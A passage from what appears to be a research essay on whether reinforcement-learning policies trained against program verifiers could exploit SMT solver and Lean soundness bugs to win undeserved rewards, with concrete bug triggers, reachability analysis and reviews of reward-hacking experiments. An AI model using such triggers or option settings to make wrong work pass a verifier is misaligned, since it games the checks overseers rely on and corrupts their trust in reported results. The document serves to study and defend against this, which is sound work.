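Philipp used much newer models and gave them a larger role. AI agents, almost all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote verified checkers for solver answers as well as the surrounding software. This work revealed some of the solver defects. Others came from a campaign that compared solvers' answers with independent oracles: cvc5, the new checkers, and exhaustive enumeration, which tries every possible solution.

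The finite-set bug mentioned earlier shows how little an oracle may need. In its default configuration, Z3 wrongly returned unsat for three conditions on a set B:

B ⊆ {0, 1, 2, 3}, 0 ∈ B, |B ∪ B| = 4

The union of B with itself is B, so B must have four elements, which makes it the whole set {0, 1, 2, 3}. A few lines of code can try all 16 subsets, find this solution and show that Z3 was wrong.

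Z3's finite-set code was new. The source file for set sizes carries a copyright notice from Microsoft (2025), and developers had already fixed soundness errors in it. Z3's *Fix set.size soundness* (2026), a July change that lists the AI tool Copilot as its author, dealt with a wrong sat in which Z3 allowed the union of {1} and {2} to have one element. The code represented the size as a sum of auxiliary numbers and required only that each be at least zero, so the total could be less than two. Z3 still returned a wrong unsat for Philipp's formula in a build that included the recent finite-set fixes, because they did not cover the size of a set's union with itself.

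Philipp also found a wrong sat result in the same theory. If the union of C and A is empty, A must be empty too, but Z3 allowed A to have a nonzero size.

Other wrong unsats in Z3 appeared only with non-default options. With the option `sat.smt`, Z3 returned unsat for this problem about an integer x:

−4 ≤ x ≤ 4, (x div 5) div 2 ≠ 0

Under the SMT-LIB standard, integer division leaves a remainder that is never negative. For x = −1, dividing by 5 gives −1 with remainder 4, since −1 = 5 × (−1) + 4. Dividing that −1 by 2 also gives −1, with remainder 1, which is not zero, so x = −1 is a solution. Many programming languages round towards zero instead, which would give 0 for every x in the range. The option `smt.arith.ignore_int` also led to wrong `unsat` results for integer problems with division. Verus uses neither option.

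Sundance, a new solver designed for program verification, had a bug in how it read its input. SMT-LIB scripts can add a constraint and later remove it. One test script required x = 1, removed that constraint, and then required x = 2. Sundance ignored the removal and returned unsat, because x cannot be both 1 and 2. The correct answer was sat, with x = 2.

The campaign also found a bug that makes clasp, a solver for answer-set programming, wrongly report "unsatisfiable". Answer-set programming is a form of logic programming in which rules determine which sets of facts are acceptable. Clasp reported that one small program had no acceptable sets when it had two. The same bug could make it report a solution as optimal when a better one existed. However, the program that normally prepares clasp's input adds an extra symbol that avoids the bug, so only input written by hand or by other tools triggers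 it.

On 18 November 2026 Philipp reported the defects in Z3, clasp and Sundance to their maintainers. Within three days the clasp maintainers had fixed both reported bugs, and the Z3 maintainers had closed all three reports, two with a fix. The Sundance maintainers planned to fix theirs with a change already under way.

These results are stronger evidence than Once4All's that AI-built tools can find wrong unsats. They provide less evidence of how easily an agent could find one alone, because Philipp does not report how many formulas the campaign tried or how much direction the agents needed. Philipp also says the accounts of the agents' work show what happened, not how often such things happen.

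Z3's developers have also written instructions, *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026), for an AI agent that handles reported soundness bugs. The agent extracts the formula from a report, runs Z3 on it in several configurations, checks the answer, and posts a comment with the formula, the command and the exact version of Z3. The instructions forbid it to fix bugs or close reports, and they don't include searching for new bugs. As a side effect, such a system creates a public collection of bugs with tested steps for triggering them.

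### Contradictions in Lean

The proof assistant Lean is a close parallel to an SMT solver. A user or a language model writes a proof, and a program called the kernel checks each step. A proof of a contradiction in Lean is as useful to a cheating policy as a wrong unsat result from a solver, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a contradiction in Lean that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean can evaluate an expression with its ordinary evaluator or by native evaluation, which compiles the expression and runs the result. For one small piece of text, the ordinary evaluator gave an empty string and native evaluation gave a non-empty one. Trail of Bits used these results to "prove" that the two strings were equal, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that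 contradiction. Native evaluation relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the kernel was not at fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and resolved the remaining mismatch within five days.

According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a later bug was in the kernel itself, which lacked a check on nested inductive types (a kind of recursive data type). The false proof also passed an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's maintainers had fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. The postmortem mentions the view that this timing was a coincidence, but it does not rule out that the AI model involved had seen the nanoda report. It also mentions the hypothesis that the two bugs surfaced so close together because strong models had become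 able to find them.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether models will exploit such bugs without being asked. Max, one of the bettors, expects that they will, because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Max also writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately found all the soundness bugs it has reported to Lean's developers, which leaves open the possibility that some turned up unplanned in training. Such a bug would be better evidence than deliberate searches that models exploit soundness bugs unprompted.

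The comparison with Lean is limited because a model that writes Lean proofs has considerable control over what the kernel receives, whereas a policy's output reaches an SMT solver only through the verifier's front end.

### Searching on instruction and searching for reward

All the solver searches above were designed to find errors. BanditFuzz's bug-finding mode, for example, gave a reward only when two solvers disagreed. A verifier-based reward does not favour exploiting a bug over solving the task properly if the policy can do both. But if the policy cannot solve the task, a false acceptance might be its only way to earn the full reward.

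The searchers could also tell when they had found a bug, because they had a second solver or another independent check. A policy receives only the reward. Training could reinforce a bug that the policy had not recognised, but the policy would find it harder to search for similar bugs on purpose.

Tools made the searches easier too. Once4All could run solvers on millions of formulas, and Sun and colleagues used other programs to shrink the formulas that exposed bugs. Tan's policy could not experiment on Z3 directly, but an agent trained with command-line access could run the verifier, and perhaps the solver, repeatedly before submitting its answer.

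Records of old bugs are harder to withhold from a policy. Once4All built its skeletons from thousands of these bugs, and the postmortem on the Lean kernel bug leaves open whether a model used a published report. Language models learn from large amounts of public text, which may include solver bug trackers, so a policy could begin reinforcement learning with some knowledge of past bugs even if nobody deliberately supplied it.

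## Whether a verifier's own queries reach the bugs

A policy trained against Dafny or Verus reaches the solver only through the verifier's front end, so it can exploit a solver bug only if one of its programs makes the front end produce a formula that triggers the bug.

### What the policy's program controls

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones et al., 2026) follows one Verus function through to its query. The function reads a list of integers and returns an upper bound, `ub`. Its loop invariant, a statement that must hold at the start of every iteration, is that `ub` is at least as large as every element read so far. Verus produces separate queries to check that the invariant holds when the loop begins, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends.

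In a simplified version of the second query, the list a is an object with no built-in meaning, and two functions, len(a) and index(a, j), stand for its length and its elements. The invariant becomes:

for all j, if 0 ≤ j < i, then index(a, j) ≤ ub

The loop body becomes an equation that sets the new bound to the larger of ub and index(a, i). A final constraint requires the invariant to fail after the iteration. Since the solver can't try every j, the formula includes a trigger, a pattern that determines when the solver applies a "for all" statement. The trigger is index(a, j), so the solver applies the invariant to j₀ when it encounters index(a, j₀).

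A policy would write the loop body and the invariant, which would determine the sums and comparisons in the query. It could also add assertions as hints, define extra functions, choose triggers and make the program longer. Attributes in the source code can also change how the front end splits up the verification condition. Dafny's *ERROR ProverError1*, which covers an error caused by a bug in Z3, advises users to do this with attributes such as `{:split_here}` and `{:focus}`. Since users can avoid a solver bug by changing the source code, a policy might be able to trigger one the same way.

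The policy has no control over much of the rest. Before simplification, the query was about 6,000 lines long, because Verus adds a large set of axioms about vectors and other standard types. A bug that these axioms alone triggered would make every program verify, including those written to fail, so developers would probably notice it quickly. The remaining bugs are more likely to depend on what varies between programs, including everything the policy writes.

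The verifier also normally chooses the solver's options, and many of the bugs found by fuzzing need unusual ones. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, counts 657 parameters in Z3 version 4.14.2. However, some languages let a source file change settings. F*, another verification language that relies on Z3, has a `#push-options` directive for changing the tool's options, and Dafny's reference manual lists an `{:options}` attribute. A training setup could reject programs that contain either, as many setups already do with `assume`.

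### The theories that verifiers use

Shah and colleagues write that verifiers use only a narrow part of what SMT solvers offer. They collected queries from existing Verus, Dafny and F* projects and removed those that needed a theory Sundance doesn't support, such as bit-vectors, non-linear arithmetic or strings. Sundance supported 91.3% of the queries in their main Verus test set, 93.0% of the Dafny queries and 97.1% of the F* queries. The supported queries need only "for all" and "there exists", functions without a built-in meaning, linear arithmetic, and data types defined by listing their possible forms.

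The table compares the theories that Dafny and Verus use with the 157 soundness bugs that Winterer and colleagues found in Z3. The bug counts include both wrong sat and wrong unsat results.

| Theory | Use by Dafny and Verus | Soundness bugs in Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | none in Philipp's 3,726 Verus queries | 56 |
| Non-linear arithmetic | Dafny; some proofs in Verus's standard library | about 50 |
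| Linear arithmetic alone | both, usually combined with other theories | 14 |
| Bit-vectors | 16 of Philipp's 3,726 Verus queries | 10 |
| Quantifiers with linear integer arithmetic and functions of unspecified meaning | central to both | 4 |

The largest group of bugs, those in strings, seems to be unreachable through Verus. Philipp's checkers can't certify a query that uses the solver's string theory, and they certified every query in the sample, so none of those queries used it.

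The two lists overlap most in non-linear arithmetic. *Internals of Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3* (Bjørner and Nachmanson, 2025) lists Verus as a user of linear arithmetic and F* as a user of both linear and non-linear arithmetic. Certora, a verifier for programs that run on blockchains, needs non-linear arithmetic on 256-bit numbers, and Dafny was the first user of Z3's non-linear arithmetic. Verus also uses some non-linear arithmetic. Philipp's checkers could not certify 87 of the proof obligations in its standard library, most of which involved non-linear arithmetic or a set of rules for reasoning about real-valued resources.

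A policy might use non-linear arithmetic more often than existing projects do. Cebeci and colleagues note that experienced users of verifiers consider it best avoided because it makes the solver's behaviour unpredictable. A policy can introduce it just by multiplying two variables in a Dafny program, and training would reinforce this if such programs earned more reward.

The low number in the last row of the table is encouraging, but it depends partly on how much the fuzzers tested that combination. A verifier's queries also involve more code than their theories suggest. Sundance handles the part of SMT that verifiers use in 13,612 lines of code, whereas Z3 has 519,367. Even a query about simple sums goes through Z3's general-purpose rewriter, which was one of the weak spots in the OpFuzz campaign.

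Even when a theory is available, the front end may block a particular formula. Z3 wrongly returned unsat for 2a/a = a/a = 1, which is satisfiable only because a can be zero. Dafny requires a proof that a divisor is not zero, so a program with these divisions but no such proof would fail a separate check, whatever Z3 returned for the rest.

### Solver bugs that verifiers have encountered

Applications exposed nearly all the soundness bugs known before the fuzzing campaigns. Most users were not looking for such bugs, so this is good evidence that ordinary queries can reach them. It doesn't show how many were reachable through verifiers, because other programs also use SMT solvers, for example to generate test inputs or write code automatically, and because the known bugs included wrong sat answers.

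Users who rely on a verifier are also unlikely to notice most wrong unsats. A wrong unsat makes verification appear to succeed, so a user may investigate only if the verifier accepts something obviously false. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that verifiers rarely reach these bugs.

Verifiers' queries do reach other kinds of solver bug. Cebeci and colleagues examined 11 queries on which Z3 was unstable, meaning that minor changes to a query could determine whether Z3 solved it. Most of the queries came from verifiers, including Dafny and Verus. Six of the 11 were unstable because of bugs in Z3, and the researchers wrote three fixes that covered all six. In two of the three bugs, Z3 failed to pass valid facts to the modules that needed them. Missing facts can prevent Z3 from finding a proof, but they can't create a false contradiction. In training, bugs of this kind would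 make a correct program lose its reward without helping a wrong one.

*Using Z3 when predicate with access to struct defined leads to inconsistency*, a user's bug report for the C verification platform Frama-C, describes a possible false proof that is less clear. Z3 4.12.2 proved "false" as the postcondition of a function, which should be impossible if the function can return. Alt-Ergo and CVC4 could not prove it, and the user suggested that Z3 might be at fault. But if Frama-C had given the solvers contradictory premises, Z3's unsat would have been correct and the other two solvers would have failed to find the contradiction. Front ends do have soundness bugs of their own. For example, Dafny's *Releases* lists a soundness fix in version 4.6.0 that concerns Dafny's own checks.

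The developers of CBMC, another verifier for C programs, changed their front end to work around a soundness issue in Z3 with constant arrays, which hold the same value at every index and are useful for representing memory that starts as all zeros. When the solver is Z3, the changed front end builds the same array with a different expression. Preiner (2026) notes that some solvers are unsound for constant arrays when the number of indices is finite. The change shows how a front end can avoid a bug that is still in the solver. It doesn't establish that CBMC ever accepted a wrong program, because "soundness issue" can also refer to a wrong sat.

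Verifiers can also remain exposed to old bugs by staying with an old solver. Dafny's *Why do I need to keep using an old version of Z3?* explains that the developers wanted the bug fixes in newer versions, but those versions performed worse on many of Dafny's queries. As of Dafny 3.9.0, they were working on an upgrade.

### A misplaced check in cvc5

The clearest case of a verifier getting a wrong unsat from a solver involves zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how the company found the bug while testing NAVe, its verifier for programs in the language Noir. NAVe turns a program into equations and passes them to cvc5. The equations are over a finite field, in which whole-number arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, here one with 77 digits.

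In these equations, b(b − 1) = 0 forces b to be a bit, since only 0 and 1 satisfy it. Programs often combine bits into a number with a weighted sum, which cvc5's developers call a bitsum:

b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + …

A bitsum of n bits can total at most 2ⁿ − 1. If the equations set it equal to a constant C of 2ⁿ or more, they contradict each other and unsat is correct.

This reasoning works only if every b is a bit. A bitsum alone doesn't guarantee that; it takes the separate equations b(b − 1) = 0. The bug was in cvc5's split solver, which handles the sums and the bit equations separately because the time needed to process them together grows exponentially with the number of bits. The solver compared C with 2ⁿ without first checking that the elements were bits. The code made that check immediately afterwards, but only for a different step.

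TBTL reduced the failing query to a single equation:

2w₀ + w₁ = 4

The equation w₁ + 2w₀ = 4 has many solutions, such as w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0. The split solver looks for bitsums even where the query doesn't mention them, and it treated w₁ + 2w₀ as a bitsum with two elements. Since 4 ≥ 2², it returned unsat. The same error could affect any bitsum of n elements set equal to a constant C ≥ 2ⁿ, although setting b₀, the element with coefficient 1, to C and every other element to 0 always gives a solution.

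If a program contained this equation and its author claimed that w₀ is always 0, a verifier would add w₀ ≠ 0 and use the solver to check whether both constraints can hold. They can, with w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0, but the faulty solver could return unsat and the false claim would pass. Almost any other claim about the program could pass too, because the supposed contradiction comes from the equation alone. A bug like this would be more useful to a policy than one tied to a single task, because the policy could put the same equation into many different programs.

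TBTL found this bug by accident, when it was running NAVe on a collection of Noir programs and noticed that cvc5 had returned unsat for a satisfiable formula. TBTL does not report that anyone had relied on a false verdict from NAVe, but the open-source version of another verifier, Picus, uses the same split solver and was exposed to the same error. The fix moved six lines of code so that the comparison with 2ⁿ happens only after the check for bits. One of the split solver's original authors approved the fix, and it became part of cvc5 on 27 February 2026.

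The case shows that a front end can accidentally produce a formula that triggers a wrong unsat. It is weaker evidence about Dafny and Verus, which use Z3 and don't depend on cvc5's finite-field code. The split solver was also fairly new, having first appeared in a 2024 paper, while the parts of Z3 that verifiers rely on most have been used for many more years.

### Evidence from Verus queries

Philipp's results for Verus are more reassuring. Verus produced 3,726 queries for 20 crates (Rust packages), and Philipp's checkers certified Z3's unsat result for each one. None of these queries could reach any of the SMT solver defects that Philipp found, including the finite-set bug.

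The sample is narrow, though. Seventeen of the crates were small examples, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight that an AI agent wrote to explore Verus's features. Together they produced only 193 queries. The other 3,533 came from the three checkers that the project had built. None of the code came from third parties, and Philipp says the results can't be used to estimate coverage for arbitrary Verus code. The finding about reachability also covers only the defects Philipp knew about.

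Finished, verified programs are also limited as evidence because a wrong unsat requires a satisfiable query, and a program with a complete proof produces none. Certification could have exposed a wrong unsat in this sample only if one of the proofs had an unnoticed gap. The same applies to the larger set of queries that Shah and colleagues used. Sundance solved about 16,000 queries from Verus, Dafny and F* projects, and a proof checker confirmed all but one of its answers. The remaining check ran out of time. Since developers had already verified these projects with Z3, the results support Z3's earlier verdicts, but they don't show how Z3 behaves on incorrect programs.

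Philipp's mutation tests are more relevant because they used altered programs. A tool made 500 small changes to verified code, such as replacing an operator, changing an index or deleting a statement. Of the 492 changed programs that compiled, 396 failed verification. An AI agent examined the other 96 and attributed none of them to a wrong answer from Z3. In most of them, the specification allowed the change or did not cover the changed code, and in ten the agent judged that the change had no effect on behaviour. If wrong unsats were common in Verus queries, these tests would probably have revealed some. But a few hundred random changes are a weak test for rare bugs, and they don't imitate a policy that keeps whatever earns a reward.

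### When the model writes the formula itself

A model might write SMT-LIB directly, for example to express a planning problem or a mathematical question as constraints. With no front end in between, it would have the same access to the solver as a fuzzer, including to strings and other theories that Verus never uses. The triggers can be very short. The formula with 2a/a takes three lines, which declare the variable, state the constraint and ask for the answer. SMT-LIB scripts can also set solver options, so the model could trigger bugs that need unusual options unless the training setup blocked those commands.

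Such a policy might not need a solver bug. If the reward depended only on getting unsat, the policy could write x < x, and the solver would correctly return unsat. A bug becomes useful when the training setup fixes part of the formula. For example, the policy might write a loop invariant in SMT-LIB, which a script then inserts into a query about a given program. If the program is wrong, no invariant can validly prove it correct, but the policy could try to write one that triggers a solver bug. The setup could accept only a small set of operations, such as addition and comparison, which would recover some of the protection that a front end provides.

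Tools such as NAVe fall between the two cases. Each statement in a Noir program becomes one or more equations over the finite field, so whoever writes the program has fairly direct control over what cvc5 receives. The trigger TBTL found is a single linear equation, which a program could state almost directly.

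## What training does with a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work

A wrong program that triggers a solver bug earns one undeserved reward. This matters for training only if the policy writes such a program at least once and the training algorithm then makes similar programs more common. The chance of the first can be calculated with elementary probability. The second depends on the algorithm, how often the policy can solve its tasks without exploiting bugs, and whether the same exploit works again.

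### How likely a policy is to hit a bug

A rollout is one output that the policy produces during training. Suppose that each rollout is a wrong program that passes because of a solver bug with probability p, independently of the others. Then N rollouts all miss the bug with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p were one in a million, to take an illustrative value, a million rollouts would have about a 63% chance of hitting the bug at least once. For 200,000 rollouts, roughly the number of Dafny calls in Tan's run, the chance would be about 18%. If p were one in a billion, a million rollouts would have only a 0.1% chance.

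The fuzzing results don't give a value for p. For any bug that the front end blocks, p is zero. p can rise during training, for example if the policy starts to use non-linear arithmetic more often, and it could start much higher if the policy has memorized a published bug.

### How strongly one success counts

Many RLVR systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several rollouts for the same prompt. Each rollout receives an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the advantage of rollout i as

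A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the rewards are all 0 or 1 and k of the G rollouts succeed, the advantage of a success follows in three steps:

1. The mean reward is k/G.
2. The standard deviation is √((k/G)(1 − k/G)).
3. A success lies 1 − k/G above the mean. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives √((G − k)/k).

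A lone success in a group of 16 therefore gets √15, or about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If half the group succeeds, each success gets 1. In a group of eight, the size Tan used, a lone success would get about 2.6. Rare successes count for more, and the formula is the same whether the program is correct or the verifier wrongly accepted it.

If every rollout fails, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Some training methods discard such groups. A task that the policy can't solve may contribute nothing for a long time, until a false acceptance gives a group its only success. Partial credit makes little difference. If the other 15 programs each received 0.1 for compiling, as some of Tan's did, the one with the full reward would still get an advantage of 3.9, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards together doesn't change the advantages.

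Some methods don't divide by the standard deviation. A lone success among 16 attempts then gets an advantage of 0.94, while each success gets 0.5 when half the group succeeds. The lone success therefore counts almost twice as much, instead of almost four times as much.

### Tasks that the policy can and cannot solve

When the policy solves a task some of the time, false acceptances compete with honest successes. Let h be the share of its outputs that are correct and e the share of its incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct output, the wrong share of all accepted outputs is

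(1 − h)e / (h + (1 − h)e).

The table applies this formula to some illustrative values.

| Share of outputs that are correct (h) | Wrong share of accepted outputs if e is one in a million | Wrong share if e is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 2 in a million | about 10% |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 83% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the policy learns almost entirely from correct programs as long as false acceptances stay at one in a million. But e could reach 5% without any change to the solver if the policy learned to write wrong programs that trigger the bug.

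In the last row, training can reinforce only false acceptances, however rare they are. A task can be in that row because it is too hard for the policy, or because a mistake in its specification prevents any correct program from satisfying it.

### What could stop an exploit from spreading

An exploit may be too rare to recur. Suppose, again for illustration, that each reward doubles the exploit's probability and that this gain lasts. If the probability starts at one in a million, the first success would take a million rollouts on average, the second another 500,000, the third another 250,000, and so on. The exploit would become common after about two million rollouts. But the gain may not last, because updates from the hundreds of thousands of rollouts on other tasks between the first two successes could undo it.

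Whether an exploit transfers between tasks also matters. If a trigger works in only one program, the policy can benefit from it only on that task. Ten visits with 16 rollouts each would give 160 chances to find it, so a one-in-a-million exploit would have about a 0.016% probability of turning up. A trigger that works in many programs, like the equation that exposed the finite-field bug in cvc5, could turn up in rollouts on any of them.

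Regularisation, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, can hold an exploit back as well. A common version subtracts a penalty from the reward: a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. For a single prompt, the ideal policy under this penalty gives each output y a probability proportional to

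(reference probability of y) × exp(reward of y / β).

On a task where nothing else earns a reward, an exploit with an initial probability of one in a million would rise to about 7 in a million with β = 0.5, to about 2% with β = 0.1 and to over 99% with β = 0.05. A weak penalty would therefore not stop the exploit, although training might never find it or might end before reaching the optimum that these figures assume. But on a task that also has correct solutions, the same formula multiplies the probabilities of correct programs and exploits by the same factor, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong does not change.

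### Why systematic errors differ from random ones

Researchers have used deliberately faulty answer checkers, weak tests and planted exploits to study the effects of false acceptances. None of these experiments used a solver bug. Separating random errors from systematic ones resolves apparent contradictions between some of the results.

A random error depends only on whether the output is correct, as if the verifier sometimes flipped a coin. Let a be the rate at which it accepts wrong outputs and b the rate at which it rejects correct ones. On average a wrong output earns a and a correct one earns 1 − b. The difference between them is

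J = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. As long as J is positive, correct outputs earn more on average, and no style of wrong output earns more than any other. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified model of GRPO and found that learning then mainly slows down. If J is negative, the policy unlearns the task.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on code with random errors added to the test results. With 5% false rejections, raising the rate of false acceptances from 5% to 50% lowered the peak test reward only from 0.892 to 0.878. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But Gupta and Joshi cite a case where Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although J (the true acceptance rate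 minus the false acceptance rate) was still 0.4.

A wrong unsat is a systematic error, since it depends on what the policy writes. The same version of Z3 with the same settings will normally give the same answer to the same query, so a program that passes once because of a bug should pass again. Random errors have no such pattern for the policy to learn. Measuring J before training would not reveal the danger, because an ordinary sample of programs would almost never include one that triggers the bug.

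Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, where the correct answer is always known. Some verifiers made random errors, while others accepted any answer containing a particular word. The table shows the percentage of new problems the models answered correctly.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
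|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two words had different effects because the models also learned the behaviour that went with each word. They put "Certainly" at the start of mostly sound calculations, but with "python" they wrote Python-like code and then invented its output.

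Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would have given to outputs containing the trigger. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, common ones led to collapse and rarer ones mostly faded away. When the trigger was "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training, the share of correct answers fell to 2%. With "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9%, it ended at 89%.

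In one smaller test, an instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect on it. In another, the "python" rule worked only half the time, and the models stopped exploiting it and learned the task almost normally. Some solver bugs might be equally unreliable as exploits, because a trigger that works in one program could fail in another where the query takes a different form.

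Each of these phrases appeared in at least 5% of outputs, at least 50,000 times as often as a one-in-a-million exploit would. Some of them still faded, which suggests that a rare solver exploit would usually fade too. However, the models could already solve about a fifth of the problems before training, so correct answers also earned rewards throughout. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about tasks on which honest work never earns a reward.

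### Errors that belong to a single task

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring verifier errors. The MBPP benchmark of short Python problems has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version has about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems with either the original tests or only the extra ones, and kept everything else the same. Each setup ran for 400 steps with five random seeds.

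The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but hardly affected what the model learned. On problems outside the training set, the model trained on the stricter tests did only 0.20 points better, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of false acceptances was about the same at the start of training as later. Two other model families gave similar results, with the share staying flat in one and falling in the other.

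Some of these acceptances were correct, since the stricter tests can also be wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stricter tests and found real bugs in 47.57% of them. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to look for weak tests.

Zhang's experiment is the best available comparison for a solver bug that affects only one task. The weak tests accepted a given wrong program every time, as a solver bug would, yet false acceptances did not spread. Zhang used no KL penalty, so that can't explain the result. False acceptances probably didn't spread because each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so a mistake that passed there was useless elsewhere. The models were small and the runs short, and the result doesn't apply to a trigger that works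 in many programs.

### When wrong outputs crowd out correct ones

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when the share of accepted outputs that are wrong grows. They assume that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward.

They divide outputs into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H), and rejected ones (N). For each group there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the group's probability grows fastest in relative terms. If s_G, s_H and s_N are these directions and q is the wrong share of accepted outputs, then q grows exactly when

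(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, measures whether a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours wrong accepted outputs over correct ones. It can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative. It tends to grow with q, because wrong outputs contribute more to the update when they make up more of the accepted ones.

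In the smallest possible case, the model has only three possible outputs, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the wrong share grows only if it is already above one half. A policy that solves 30% of its tasks and triggers a solver bug once in a million rollouts would be far below that threshold. It would be above the threshold on a task that it solves honestly less often than it triggers the bug.

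Real models use the same parameters for many outputs, which can lower the threshold. In simulations with such a model, correctness rose throughout when the wrong share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%. The reward increased in all three cases.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can reliably detect false acceptances from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, outputs and verdicts, and it would be identical if all the accepted outputs were correct. This applies to wrong unsats too. They show that regularisation can't guarantee fewer wrong outputs without risking the loss of correct ones. Further information about correctness has to come from another source, such as an audit or, for a solver bug, perhaps a second solver.

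In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the correct ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then repeated the training, but audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the updates to make the wrong ones less likely. Correctness rose to 95.2%.

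The experiment shows how thoroughly an exploit can take over, but the exploit was already very common when reinforcement learning began. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the verifier would accept. A solver exploit would first have to grow from almost nothing. Random audits would probably miss it while it was rare, although they could catch it once it became common.

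### Training against degraded verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which the correct reward can be calculated exactly. In most experiments on reward hacking, researchers have to estimate it. In this task, an access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all. The model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it.

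Suppose a request is blocked only because it sends secret data to an outside address. A good explanation names those two features. The exact reward combines precision (the share of named features that matter) and recall (the share of relevant features that the explanation names). An explanation that names all ten features has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1, and a combined score of about 0.33.

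One of the seven degraded verifiers checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. All ten features together are always enough, so it gave full marks to explanations padded with irrelevant ones. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps and also calculated the exact reward. The table shows the exact reward on access policies outside the training set. Before this training, that reward was 0.731.

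| Reward used in training | Exact reward afterwards (one figure per run) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Named features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only, ignoring the explanation | 0.714 |
| Each feature misread with probability 5% | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread with probability 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| One rule missing from the verifier's copy of the access policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
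| Language model as judge | 0.865 |

In the first of the two runs that rewarded any sufficient set of features, the faulty verifier gave a score of 0.940, while the exact reward was 0.667. The model had learned to name more features. Rewarding only the correct decision gave nearly every output full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

A verifier could also make many mistakes without doing harm. Leaving out one important rule changed about 10% of all decisions, but the verifier still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure selection error, the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher. In their main set of experiments, the damage was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps with a usable learning signal. When this product was the same, verifiers that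 scored explanations too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too harshly.

When the researchers repeated the work with different software and models, rewarding any sufficient set did damage again in all ten runs, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. The damage was much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They could not explain the difference.

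The padding exploit was easy to find because the model already named five or six features before training, when about three mattered. A solver bug would be much harder to find. Selection error would also be a poor warning of one. On a test set of ordinary correct and incorrect programs, Z3's selection error would be near zero, and so would the predicted damage, even if the policy later learned to trigger a bug.

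### Shortcuts on hard logic problems

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a task closer to formal verification. The model sees descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and must find a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train.

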